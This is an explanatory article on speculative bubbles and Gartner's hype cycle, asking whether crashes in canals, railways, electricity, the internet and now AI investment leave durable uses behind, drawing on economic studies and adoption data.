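# Technology bubbles, hype cycles and whether a collapse leads to more durable uses

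## What the claim says and what it takes for granted

When a new technology attracts a lot of money at once, the share prices of the companies involved sometimes rise far beyond what their later earnings can support, and then fall. Economists call this a bubble. Canals, railways, electricity and the internet each went through at least one, and each stayed in use after investors had taken their losses. Many people conclude that a crash ends the speculation while the useful part survives, often with new owners and at a lower price. Since 2025, executives, investors and commentators have applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence, usually to argue that a collapse in AI shares would do less harm than it seems.

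The best-known version comes from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who called the surge of AI investment an "industrial bubble" at a technology conference in Turin on 3 October 2025. He contrasted it with financial bubbles, such as the banking crisis of 2008, which he considers purely harmful. In an industrial bubble, he argued, investors are too excited to tell good ideas from bad, so they fund every experiment. Many of them lose their money, but "society benefits from those inventions". PPC Land's *Bezos compares AI investment surge to internet bubble at Italian Tech Week* quotes his two examples at length. Investors in 1990s biotechnology lost money as a group, but the industry produced a couple of life-saving drugs. The companies that laid fibre-optic cable during the internet boom went bankrupt, but the cable stayed in the ground for others to use.

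Bezos did not weigh the drugs against the losses. *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI's Sam Altman* (Paoli, 2025) cites a figure of more than $40 billion for the cumulative net losses of public biotech companies by 2004. The drugs may have been worth far more than that to patients, but the distinction leaves out losses on that scale. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already told reporters in August 2025 that AI was in a bubble but that the economy would still come out well ahead. A year later, the telecoms analyst Vish Nandlall (2026) made the idea more specific in *What will an AI crash look like?*, writing that a crash like the fibre bust could leave investors with huge losses while utilities and infrastructure funds buy cheap assets for the next phase of growth.

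The economist and columnist Tim Harford replied to Bezos in *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025), published in the *Financial Times* on 6 November 2025. He concedes that new ideas are easy to copy, so most of their value goes to people other than the inventor, a benefit that economists call a spillover. Harford cites an estimate by the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus that innovating American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001. If AI turns out similarly, it could ruin its investors and still be good for society. But Harford doubts that the money will go to the right projects if prices no longer reflect value or people are investing because they fear missing out. William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, told him that paying for railways through a bubble left Britain with a very inefficient network, whereas much of Europe had used central planning.

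Bezos compares a world that has the technology and the losses with a world that has neither, while Quinn compares it with a world that got the same technology another way. Much of the disagreement over "good" bubbles arises because people don't say which comparison they are making.

### The terms

For this claim, a *bubble* is a rise in asset prices well above what the assets' future earnings justify, followed by a fall. The definition concerns only prices, so even an excellent technology can be in a bubble. Internet shares in the late 1990s are the usual example. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, lost nearly 80% of its value after March 2000 and took 15 years to regain its old high, according to Reuters' *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble* (2025).

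*Boom and bust* is a looser term than *bubble*. It covers any large rise and fall in prices or investment, whether or not the rise was justified. Amazon's shares, for example, fell from $113 to $6 around 2000, while according to Bezos its customers and gross profits grew every month. Given Amazon's later success, it is debatable whether $113 was too high.

*Overinvestment* means building more capacity than its revenue can pay for. In his 2002 speech *Economic volatility*, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, described how capacity in American high-tech manufacturing grew by more than 40% in 2000 and exceeded demand, even though demand for some of the products was doubling or tripling every year. *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025), a briefing from EconoFact, a network of economists, distinguishes overinvestment in physical capacity from a bubble in prices, but notes that the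 two usually occur together.

*Durable use* is use that continues because it pays for itself, without speculative funding. British canals are an example. A quarter of a century after the canal mania, four in five paid a dividend, by Reuters' count, and coal was cheaper to move than before.

A *counterfactual* is what would have happened otherwise, here without the boom or without the bust. Without its railway boom, Britain would almost certainly still have built railways, but probably more slowly or to a plan. *Survivorship bias* is the error of judging from the successes because the failures have been forgotten, as when someone assesses the dot-com companies by looking at Amazon and overlooks the failed online grocer Webvan.

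### Why nobody can be sure of a bubble until it bursts

Greenspan said in the same 2002 speech that a bubble was very hard to identify until its bursting confirmed it. He was partly defending himself, since critics blamed the Federal Reserve for letting share prices rise unchecked. Gongloff (2002) reported for CNN/Money that a private research firm had found evidence that Greenspan recognised the bubble in the late 1990s and considered acting against it. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Greenspan admitted that he had suspected a bubble, which is far short of having measured one.

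The difficulty is that anyone can see a price and nobody can see the value it is supposed to reflect. Greenspan's own arithmetic illustrates this well. Between 1995 and 2000 the price of the 500 large American companies in the S&P index rose from 15 times their yearly earnings to nearly 30 times. A standard valuation formula links that ratio to what investors expect:

$$k \cdot \frac{E}{P} = r + b - g$$

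Here $k$ is the share of earnings that companies pay out, $E/P$ is earnings divided by price, $r$ is the riskless interest rate, $b$ is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares, and $g$ is the growth rate of earnings. Greenspan took $k$ as 0.6, which makes the left side 4% at 15 times earnings and 2% at 30 times. Interest rates adjusted for inflation had barely moved, so investors either expected earnings to grow two percentage points faster *forever*, or demanded two points less for bearing risk, or some mixture of the two. Permanent extra growth on that scale would be extraordinary. But an investor in 1999 who thought the economy had become both more productive and more stable had a coherent case for much of the rise, and no data available at the time could refute it.

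*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI, describes the same difficulty as a joint-test problem, following the economist Eugene Fama. Any test of whether a price is wrong also tests the model used to estimate the right price. If an AI share looks too expensive, the market may have mispriced it, or the analyst's model may have left out some of the growth.

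Another approach is to ignore value and look at what usually happens after prices soar. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, found 40 cases since 1928 in which the shares of an American industry at least doubled within two years and beat the wider market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them a crash followed, which they defined as a fall of 40% within two years. In health care, one of the 19 that didn't crash, shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then rose by an average of over 65% a year for three more years. Even when a crash came, prices peaked on average six months after the run-up first met the test, and gained another 30% in the meantime.

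An observer can still say that a crash has become likely, but can rarely say that it is certain or when it will come. The chance of a crash was about 20% after a two-year rise of 50% relative to the market, 53% after a rise of 100% and 80% after one of 150%. Rising volatility and heavy issuance of new shares also helped to identify the run-ups that ended in a crash. Greenwood and colleagues point out that histories of bubbles mostly study the ones that burst, so few readers have heard of run-ups that didn't, such as health-care shares in 1978.

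Statistical tests on AI shares have not settled the matter either. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) applies two tests to 12 large technology and chip companies for the years 2022 to 2026. Both look for explosive growth, in which a price accelerates away from its past level instead of drifting. The older test assumes that the size of daily price swings stays constant, and it found a bubble in 11 of the 12 companies. The paper's own test lets the size of the swings vary, and it found a bubble in six of them. For the Nasdaq as a whole, this second test found no bubble between 2020 and 2026, though it does detect the one in the late 1990s. "Collapse" in these results should not be read as a crash.

  

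The newer test dates the end of the bubble in shares of the chipmaker Nvidia to September 2024, when their price stopped accelerating. The shares still stood at about $147 that November, roughly eight times their price in January 2023.

A technology's later success or failure also does not settle whether there was a bubble. Wang and Chen note that many internet companies of the late 1990s were wildly overpriced, even though the internet became central to the economy.

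### Five steps

The claim that a crash leaves something useful behind is a chain of five claims, each of which depends on an assumption that its supporters seldom state.

1. **Speculation builds more than expected profits justify.** The money has to reach construction or research, and not just bid up existing shares. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who defends bubbles in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, concedes that Silicon Valley's dot-com companies left no lasting infrastructure. The telecoms companies did.
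2. **The assets outlast their owners.** Track and cable survive a bankruptcy. AI chips are a harder case: Thompson notes that most of the big cloud companies write them off over five years, and thinks even that may be generous.
3. **The bust makes them cheap.** Someone who buys from a bankrupt builder pays what the asset will fetch, whatever it cost to build, and can charge customers less. This requires a buyer with money in the aftermath of a crash. It also requires an asset that is cheap to run, since a data centre acquired for nothing still has an electricity bill.
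4. **New users find uses that pay.** The economist Brad DeLong, in *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots*, separates plain waste from overbuilding that ruins the builder and benefits everyone else. To the investor they look the same. A newer technology can also take the uses away, as railroads did to canals built in the first half of the 19th century.
5. **This happens sooner or better than it would have without the boom.** Here the claim depends on a counterfactual.

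Historians can check the first four against company accounts, maps and prices. The last concerns a history that never took place, and the evidence for it has to be indirect. The chain is also weaker than any one link. If each step held four times in five, and independently of the rest, all five would hold together only about a third of the time. (They are probably not independent, so this is only an illustration.)

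### A weak version and a strong one

People who say that bubbles leave something useful behind may mean either of two things. The weak version is that useful technologies often survive a crash. Advisor Perspectives' *The AI Bubble's Shaky Math* (2025) says that Wall Street suffered after the dot-com boom, while ordinary Americans kept the infrastructure. The economist and investor William Janeway, whom DeLong quotes, observes that nobody tore up the railroad tracks. Hardly anyone disputes this version. Even the Reuters column arguing that no bubble is good accepts that canals cut the cost of moving coal and that fibre from the 1990s made video streaming possible.

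The strong version of the claim is that the boom, or the crash, *causes* the durable use. Thompson, drawing on the economist Carlota Perez, calls past bubbles "not regrettable, but necessary" because the money-losing investments made the productive period possible, and says the crash marked its start. Thompson also cites Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, whose book *Boom* treats a bubble as a way of coordinating people. For example, internet providers made online shops a better bet, and the shops gave people a reason to pay for internet access. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, emphasizes the crash instead. It says the dot-com bust ruined companies such as Pets.com and many amateur speculators, "and only then did the internet blossom."

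Bezos's recollections fit the first of these causes much better than the second. If Amazon gained customers every month while its shares collapsed, then online shopping was growing before the crash and kept growing through it. Thompson's best examples also predate the crash. Microsoft introduced the technique that lets a web page update without reloading in 1999, and Google dates from 1998. Both are evidence that the boom may have helped, but neither is much evidence that the crash did. Amazon is a single company that survived, so its growth doesn't refute the claim, but the order of events is weak evidence that the crash caused what followed.

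The weak version is well supported, but this lends very little support to the strong one. Suppose a technology booms, crashes five years later, and is in wide and profitable use 20 years after the boom began. Without the boom, that use might have taken 30 years to arrive, or the same 20. It might also have taken only 15, because the crash frightened lenders away for a decade or speculators put the lines in the wrong places. People observe the same history in all three cases. The weak version is true in each of them, but the strong version is true only if the use would have taken 30 years without the boom.

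More examples of surviving technologies do little to test the claim. The DeepLearning.AI article cites a study of 51 innovations of the 19th and 20th centuries, 37 of which led to bubbles. If bubbles are that common, most technologies in use today will have had one, whether bubbles speed up development, slow it down or make no difference. The informative cases are the 14 innovations without a bubble and the technologies that failed after one, though a list of notable innovations probably underrepresents those failures.

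Thompson does attempt a comparison of this kind. Meta has reported $83.2 billion in costs and $10.8 billion in revenue from virtual and augmented reality since late 2020, with little to show for it, and Thompson wonders whether many speculative start-ups would have made more progress than one large company. That's the right sort of question, but Thompson also acknowledges that Meta would blame the state of the technology. In that case, the causation may run the other way. Investors may have stayed out because the product wasn't promising, and a bubble might only have added to the losses.

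Even if a boom did bring a technology forward, the benefit may not have outweighed the harm. The Reuters column partly blames the 2008 financial crisis on the low interest rates the Federal Reserve used to cushion the dot-com crash, and telecoms companies' accounts do not include that harm.

Better evidence would come from countries that built the same technology with and without a mania, from rates of adoption before and after a crash, and from technologies that crashed and stayed down. The main episodes that offer such comparisons are these:

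| Technology | Peak | Bust | What the boom built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canals, Britain | Early 1790s | 1793 | Waterways for coal and other heavy goods |
| Railways, Britain | 1836 | 1837 | The first main lines between cities |
| Railways, Britain | 1845 | 1845–1850 | Much of the national network |
| Railways, Britain | Mid-1860s | 1866 | Further lines, many of them competing |
| Railroads, United States | 1873 | September 1873 | About 30,000 miles of track from 1865 |
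| Electricity, cars and radio, United States | 1929 | 1929–1932 | Power networks and factories |
| Expert systems (AI programs made of hand-written rules) | Mid-1980s | From 1987 | Specialised software and computers |
| Internet and telecoms | March 2000 | 2000–2002 | Fibre-optic networks and web companies |

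## The hype cycle and whether technologies follow it

People who expect a slumping technology to recover often cite the hype cycle, a model from the technology research and advisory firm Gartner. In the model, expectations of a new technology rise sharply, collapse, and then climb to a lasting level. The best available count suggests that only about a fifth of technologies follow this pattern, and that most technologies that slump stay down.

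### Origin and stages

The idea is slightly older than Gartner's chart. In 1992 Howard Fosdick published an article in *Enterprise Systems Journal*, a small-circulation magazine, with a graph in which publicity for a technology peaks well before computer departments can make good use of it. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, adapted the graph for a 1995 report called "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle". David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of cryptocurrencies who traced this history, points out that Fosdick never assumed that technologies would follow the whole path. Fosdick wanted to help computer departments tell the technologies that would succeed from those that would fail, by looking for early users who could say "it works, because it worked for us."

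Gartner's version has five stages, which Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe in some detail:

1. At the *technology trigger*, a breakthrough or public demonstration attracts attention, usually when only laboratory prototypes exist.
2. At the *peak of inflated expectations*, the press is enthusiastic and start-ups crowd in, but the products work poorly and almost nobody has adopted them.
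3. In the *trough of disillusionment*, some early trials fail in public, the press loses interest, and suppliers merge or go out of business.
4. On the *slope of enlightenment*, better products arrive and companies learn what the technology is good for. At the start of this stage, often well under 5% of the potential market has adopted it.
5. The *plateau of productivity* begins at around 30% adoption, when mainstream companies start to buy.

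Linden and Fenn expected a normal technology to take five to eight years to move through the hype cycle, and slow ones such as email to take one or two decades. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) gives a typical range of three to five years.

The 2003 chart plots visibility on the vertical axis against maturity on the horizontal axis. Gartner now describes the vertical axis as expectations, which differ from visibility. A scandal, for example, makes a technology more visible but lowers what people expect of it.

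Gartner's analysts place each technology on the hype cycle by consensus, without a formula. They go mainly by the amount of hype at first, then give more weight to performance and adoption as evidence comes in. A technology can also have different positions for different uses. In 2003 Linden and Fenn put speech recognition on the Slope of Enlightenment for call centres and in the Trough of Disillusionment for desktop computers.

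### Two curves drawn as one

Because the analysts change what they look at along the way, the curve joins two different things. Linden and Fenn attribute the first part to "vacuous hype", mainly in the media, and the second to better performance and growing adoption. A simple way to write this is as a sum:

$$E(t) = A(t) + M(t)$$

Here $E$ is the height of the curve at time $t$, $A$ is attention, which rises and then fades, and $M$ is the maturity of the technology, which rises slowly if the technology works. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the problem of predicting a recovery.

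| Year | Attention | Maturity, if the technology works | Curve if it works | Curve if it never matures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 100 |
| 3 | 60 | 3 | 63 | 60 |
| 4 | 25 | 8 | 33 | 25 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 6 | 5 | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| 7 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The successful technology and the failed one look almost identical for the first three years. The successful one then recovers, and all of that recovery comes from the maturity column. The height of the peak and the depth of the fall don't affect it. Gartner's curve rises after the trough because Gartner assumes the technology works.

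Because the hype cycle curve is the sum of attention and maturity, it dips only while attention falls faster than maturity rises. A technology that matures quickly and attracts little attention may therefore succeed without a slump. Linden and Fenn give instant messaging and text messages as examples.

In Gartner's model, a technology recovers because suppliers fix their products and customers gain experience. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, a 2024 article in The Economist, describes a version common in Silicon Valley, in which investment made during the euphoria also pays for infrastructure that later brings the technology into general use. Linden and Fenn do not make this argument, so their model does not itself support the idea that bubbles leave useful assets behind.

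The curve isn't a chart of share prices either, and expectations and spending can move in opposite directions. In March 2025 Gartner (2025) forecast that worldwide spending on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) would rise by 76% that year, to $644 billion. In the same announcement its analyst John-David Lovelock said that expectations of the technology were declining because so many early trials had failed. Linden and Fenn do mention a "microbubble" in start-ups at the peak, after which later investors can buy in cheaply.

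### How many technologies complete the course

Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies conform to the hype cycle because human nature stays the same whatever the technology. But they listed many exceptions. "Phoenix" technologies, in which they included AI, swing repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment. "Ghost" technologies basically work but never attract enough users. Others go extinct when a competitor overtakes them, shrink to a niche, or are absorbed into other products. With all these exceptions allowed, it is hard to think of a technology's history that would count against the model, so researchers who wanted to test it had to compare technologies with the five stages alone.

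Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined 46 technologies in the charts that Gartner published for the energy industry between 2003 and 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they also collected counts of news articles and internet searches, which should rise and fall with the curve if the curve measures public attention. They strongly criticised Gartner's approach and urged the firm to adopt an explicit mathematical model, so that its analysts could use measurements to place technologies on the curve. The study is better evidence that Gartner's method was loose than of how often the curve fits, because three technologies from one industry are too few to show that.

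van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, took three cases from different fields: internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. The shape of the hype varied a lot between them. How well a field coped with disappointment depended partly on how expectations at different levels affected one another, such as hopes for a single project and hopes for the whole field. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, then looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies there.

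None of these studies shows how common the full cycle is. That requires following many technologies from one year's chart to the next, which Michael Mullany, an investor, did in 2016 with every chart of emerging technologies that Gartner had published since 2000. Mullany concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" (quoted in *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*). Mullany argued that people believe otherwise because of survivorship bias and because they unconsciously remember their past predictions as better than they were.

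The Economist extended this work in 2024, combining Gartner's placements with its own calculations. It found that "perhaps a fifth" of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. It estimated that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough do not rise again.

By this estimate, about 40 of every 100 technologies in the trough will recover. Predicting that a technology will recover because it has slumped would therefore be wrong about 60% of the time.

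The two estimates together also give a rough idea of how common slumps are. If 20 of every 100 new technologies complete the course, and those 20 are 40% of the technologies that slumped, then about 50 slumped and 50 never did. A slump is a bad sign if more than 20 of the 50 that never slumped succeeded, and a good sign if fewer did. The Economist reports that many technologies, including cloud computing, solar power and social media, came into wide use without a slump, but it doesn't estimate how many.

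Other evidence can shift the odds a long way. Suppose that 80% of the technologies that will recover have customers in the trough who keep paying because the product works for them, and that only 20% of the others do. Of the original 100, 44 would then have such customers, and 32 of those 44 would recover, or 73%. Of the 56 without such customers, only 8 would recover, or 14%. I.e. Fosdick's question about early users separates the two groups, which the slump itself can't do, since all 100 have slumped. (The 80% and 20% are made up for the example.)

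The estimate of six in ten is rough. It rests on the opinions of Gartner's analysts, and Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that such "vibe-based data" can't settle much. Technologies also drop out of the charts, so anyone counting has to decide whether a missing one failed, succeeded or changed its name. Generative AI was on Gartner's 2024 chart of emerging technologies, but BigDATAwire found it missing from the 2025 edition, although Gartner still had it on a separate chart for AI. Technologies can also skip stages, as Gerard noticed with smartphones, which appeared on the slope in 2006 without ever having been at the peak.

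"Do not rise again" can only mean "have not risen yet", so a longer wait would probably push the share that recovers above 40%. In 2003, for example, Linden and Fenn listed video on demand as a ghost technology, and many people now watch television that way. The count also gives the internet the same weight as carbon nanotubes, so it may be a poor guide to the largest technologies. Even so, the estimate would have to be very wrong for a slump to be a reason to expect recovery.

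### Why promises overshoot

Researchers in a separate field, the sociology of expectations, study how hype affects the people who hear it. A forecast about a technology can influence the technology's development by changing how much money and effort go into it. Van Lente and colleagues call this the "performative force" of expectations.

The process usually starts when researchers or companies promise results to win funding and partners. Once funders commit money, they want those results by a certain date, and the promise becomes an obligation. Rivals then have to promise at least as much, since a cautious forecast looks like a lack of ambition. When the results are late, the disappointment can spread to people in the field who never made the promises.

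Bakker and Budde, in *Technological hype and disappointment*, studied hype around hydrogen and fuel cells. New technologies often get stuck in what they call waiting games. Carmakers have little reason to sell hydrogen cars without filling stations, and nobody wants to build the stations until there are cars to use them. Hype can end the wait by convincing each side that the other is about to move. In the hydrogen case, it set off a real race to innovate but also to make bigger promises, and disappointment followed.

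This is close to Hobart and Huber's argument that a bubble coordinates people, and a boom could plausibly speed up a technology's development this way. But it only works if people keep believing the promise until the technology is ready. If they stop too early, the field has to raise money from funders who feel misled, and may end up worse off than if it had promised less. Hydrogen is only one case, so it can't show which effect is usually larger.

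Gartner's charts may affect the expectations they describe. Steinert and Leifer say the model strongly influences large companies' technology strategy and investment decisions. If managers cancel projects because Gartner has put a technology in the trough, they add to the decline.

### Gartner's defence

Gartner presents the hype cycle as a guide to timing, meant to help clients avoid adopting a technology too early, giving up too soon, adopting too late or hanging on too long. Linden and Fenn advised even adventurous companies to adopt a technology before the trough only if it was strategically important to them. They recommended choosing between technologies with other tools that rate them against each other. Gartner now says that some innovations "fall off along the way", and Gerard found that its 2018 guide had a category for those that become obsolete before they reach the plateau.

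This is a reasonable defence for a company deciding whether to run a trial. If a technology in the trough has a 40% chance of recovery, a trial is worthwhile on average when the benefit from a recovery is more than two and a half times the cost of the trial. Many small trials would pass that test. A shareholder who has put a lot of money into one technology is in a different position, because small trials can't make up for the loss if that technology stays down.

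The advice also assumes that a company can tell where a technology is on the curve, but at the time, the bottom of a trough looks much the same as the middle of a permanent decline.

### Where Gartner has placed AI

In its August 2025 chart for AI, Gartner placed generative AI in the trough (BigDATAwire, 2025). Many company projects had stalled, and only 43% of organisations told Gartner that their data was ready for AI. On the same chart, Gartner placed AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with some independence, at the peak (Gartner, 2025).

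A year later, the parts of generative AI had moved at different speeds. In July 2026, Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) rated large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as the most mature technology on the chart. Gartner expected assistants such as ChatGPT, and applications with generative AI built in, to reach the plateau soon. Technologies can also move backwards. In 2024, Gartner moved cloud AI services from the slope back to the trough, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024).

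AI agents were still at the peak of Gartner's hype cycle in 2026. *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* cites a survey in which 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years, the most ambitious adoption plans for any emerging technology in the survey. Gartner (2026) nevertheless expected companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk control.

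These placements fit the 2003 guide badly. Linden and Fenn described almost no adoption at the peak and under 5% at the start of the slope that follows the trough. Agents were still at the peak with 17% adoption, more than three times that second figure. The measures differ somewhat, since the survey counts any organisation that has deployed an agent, and Gartner notes that most deployments are narrow. Linden and Fenn also allowed for "fast-runner" technologies, whose adoption takes off before or during the peak. Still, Gartner is unlikely to have put agents at the peak because of low use. The placement mostly reflects how far companies' plans exceed what they have done so far.

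In a Gartner survey, 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. That is below the 30% adoption at which Linden and Fenn's plateau begins, though a company can use AI assistants every day without meeting either description.

In 2024 The Economist used its count to argue that AI might well not recover from its loss of hype, and concluded that "easy come, easy go" was a better guide than the hype cycle. Generative AI has since done better than that, which is consistent with the count, since it implies that four in ten technologies in the trough recover. This doesn't mean that AI has already been through its bust. Gartner's 2025 trough was a fall in expectations, in a year when the firm forecast a 76% rise in spending, so the recovery doesn't show what would happen after a collapse in investment.

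## Why some new technologies attract too much money

The first of the five steps is the claim that speculation leads to more building than expected profits justify. This happens with some important technologies and not with others. Radio shares soared and collapsed in the 1920s, while insulin, which reached patients in the same decade, set off no speculation. Showing that investors lost money is much easier than showing that they were foolish to invest, and economists still disagree about whether they were foolish even in the dot-com boom.

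### Technologies with and without bubbles

*Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), by the entrepreneurship professors Goldfarb and Kirsch, compares 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970. They deliberately included technologies that had no bubble. As they explain, even if every Triple Crown winner ate mostly oats, a breeder would learn nothing from this without checking what the losing horses ate. They took their list from research on long waves in the economy, which selects innovations for their importance, so the sample is a poor guide to technologies that attracted a lot of money and then disappeared.

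Goldfarb and Kirsch call an episode a bubble only if prices rose and fell a lot, many inexperienced investors bought in, and a recognisable story about the technology was circulating. They don't rely on prices alone. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932, and they point out that the chart would look the same whether the buyers of 1929 were foolish or had made a reasonable bet on radio that went wrong. Some cases remain unclear even with the other two conditions. In 1879 Bell's telephone company struggled to sell its $100 shares for $50, but within months of a legal settlement with its main rival it was selling them for $600. Goldfarb and Kirsch leave open whether this was a bubble because the surviving records don't show what kind of people bought the shares.

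They identify four factors that make a bubble more likely. The first is uncertainty about who will profit. In the early 1920s radio clearly worked, but nobody knew whether the profits would come from making sets, making transmitters or broadcasting. Department stores ran stations to bring in customers, and RCA broadcast to sell more radios. Investors backed each possibility, and together they bid up the whole sector.

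A new technology can attract too much money without any investor being obviously unreasonable. Suppose five companies are competing for a market that only one can win, and each company's backers think it has a one-in-three chance. Those chances add up to 167%, so if investors pay according to those odds, they pay two-thirds more for the five companies than the whole market is worth. A strong patent prevents this. Once the US Supreme Court had upheld Alexander Graham Bell's claims, people who believed in the telephone had only one company to back.

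The second factor is the presence of *pure-play firms*, publicly traded companies whose fortunes depend almost wholly on one technology. An investor who believed in electric cars in 2019 could buy shares in Tesla, whereas General Motors' shares depended mostly on petrol cars. The third is a shared story about how the technology will make money. Such a story is much easier to tell about flight than about Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic, and a single event can get many people to believe the same story. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 airline and aircraft companies sold shares to the public for the first time.

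The last factor is an influx of novice investors, who tend to buy what they have used themselves and may mistake a useful product for a profitable one. Professional investors can be novices too. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of all venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% in 2000, when the dot-com boom peaked.

Two of these factors, the story and the novices, are also part of Goldfarb and Kirsch's definition of a bubble, which weakens the result. If an episode counts as a bubble only when novices were present, every bubble in any sample will have novices. It is more informative to compare technologies that had any large boom and bust with technologies that had none. Goldfarb and Kirsch do have a measure of speculative activity for this, called "frothiness". They also discuss technologies that didn't have a bubble even though their theory predicts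 one.

They then applied the finished framework to 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, liquid-crystal displays and keyhole surgery. According to *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019), an announcement from the Robert H. Smith School of Business at their own university, the four conditions helped to separate speculation from reasonable risk-taking in every case. But anyone who scored the internet in the 2010s already knew what had happened to internet shares, so this is a weaker test than a forecast.

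### The same lamps in Cleveland and London

The most useful comparison in Goldfarb and Kirsch is between electric lighting in two cities. In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve electric arc lamps. Newspapers reported that the lamps turned night into day, and people soon took it for granted that electric light would spread. But it was unclear how to make money from it, since electricity meters didn't exist yet. Wealthy local businessmen who knew Brush put up the capital and mostly kept their shares, which hardly anyone else could buy. Promoters of perhaps forty dubious lighting companies also tried to raise money in Cleveland, apparently with little success.

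Brush's lamps led to a bubble in London. The Anglo-American Brush company gave smaller companies, known as "little Brushes", exclusive rights to different territories. In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital. The London Stock Exchange listed small companies that had no chance of a listing in New York. It also settled trades only once a fortnight, so people could buy shares they couldn't afford and hope to sell them before payment was due. The Anglo-American company's shares lost £600,000 in value over three days in mid-May.

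After the crash, Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, passed a law that slowed the spread of electric lighting. London still lacked widespread electric lighting well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York already had it. The fifth step of the claim needs this kind of comparison, and this one counts against the claim because the city that had the bubble got electric light later. It's only one case, though, and the gas companies might have got their law without a crash.

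The comparison is also weaker evidence about investors than it looks, because before 1900 Cleveland's newspapers quoted share prices for only two of the companies connected with Brush. If the others' shares sold at inflated prices, there would be no record of it. The failure of the forty promoters is better evidence that speculation was limited.

### How prices can rise and fall without folly

Pástor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, argue that there was not necessarily a bubble. Their argument is based on the fact that when growth compounds, uncertainty about the growth rate raises the average outcome.

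Suppose a company's profits are certain to grow by 10% a year for 15 years, compounded continuously. Each dollar of profit becomes $4.48. If profits will instead grow by either 5% or 15% a year, with equal probability, each dollar becomes either $2.12 or $9.49, for an average of $5.80. Expected growth is still 10%, but expected profit is about 30% higher because the company gains more in the good case than it loses in the bad one.

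If the growth rate $g$ follows a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the general formula over $T$ years is:

$$E\left[e^{gT}\right] = e^{\,mT + s^2T^2/2}$$

The term $s^2T^2/2$ is the effect of uncertainty. With $m$ = 10%, $T$ = 15 and $s$ = 5%, it adds about 32% to the expected value. Suppose investors then learn more about the company and still expect 10% growth, but are surer of it, so $s$ falls to 2%. The expected value drops by about 21% without any bad news.

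The same arithmetic makes it hard to judge investors by their results. Much of the expected value comes from a small chance of very fast growth, so the typical outcome is worse than the average. In the example with $s$ at 5%, profits fall short of their expected value about 65% of the time, even if investors priced the company perfectly.

But 21% is far less than the Nasdaq's fall of nearly 80%. For fading uncertainty alone to cause that drop over the same 15 years, $s$ would have to fall from about 12% to zero. Investors would initially have had to see a one-in-six chance that profits would grow by more than 22% a year for 15 years. That might be reasonable for a single start-up, but is hard to believe for a whole index. In a later version of their paper, quoted in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026), Pástor and Veronesi also cite an unprecedented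 decline in the profitability of Nasdaq companies in 2000 and 2001.

Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) explains that, if the argument holds for AI, shares will become cheaper relative to earnings as the technology's economic importance becomes clearer. Share prices wouldn't have to fall, since earnings could grow faster than prices.

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, added a second reason for prices to fall, which is a change in the kind of risk investors bear. While a technology is used only on a small scale, its failure would hardly affect an investor's other holdings. Investors can spread this risk across many companies, so they demand little extra return for it. Once the whole economy is about to adopt the technology, a disappointment would hurt almost every company at once. Investors can't spread that risk,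 so they demand a higher return, which means they pay less for the same expected profits.

Good news about the technology raises expected profits, which pushes prices up, but it also makes adoption across the economy more likely, which pushes prices down. In the 2009 model, the first effect dominates early on, and the second can dominate just before adoption. The resulting rise and fall in prices looks like a bubble in hindsight because historians study the technologies that the economy went on to adopt. Investors at the time didn't know which technologies those would be, and in the model they never expect prices to fall.

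Pástor and Veronesi found several of the expected signs in the dot-com years. Between 1997 and 2002 the Nasdaq's *beta*, a measure of how strongly shares move with the market, doubled, and its volatility tripled. They also found that American railroad shares fell more than others before and during 1857, soon after railroads began to expand west of the Mississippi.

### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

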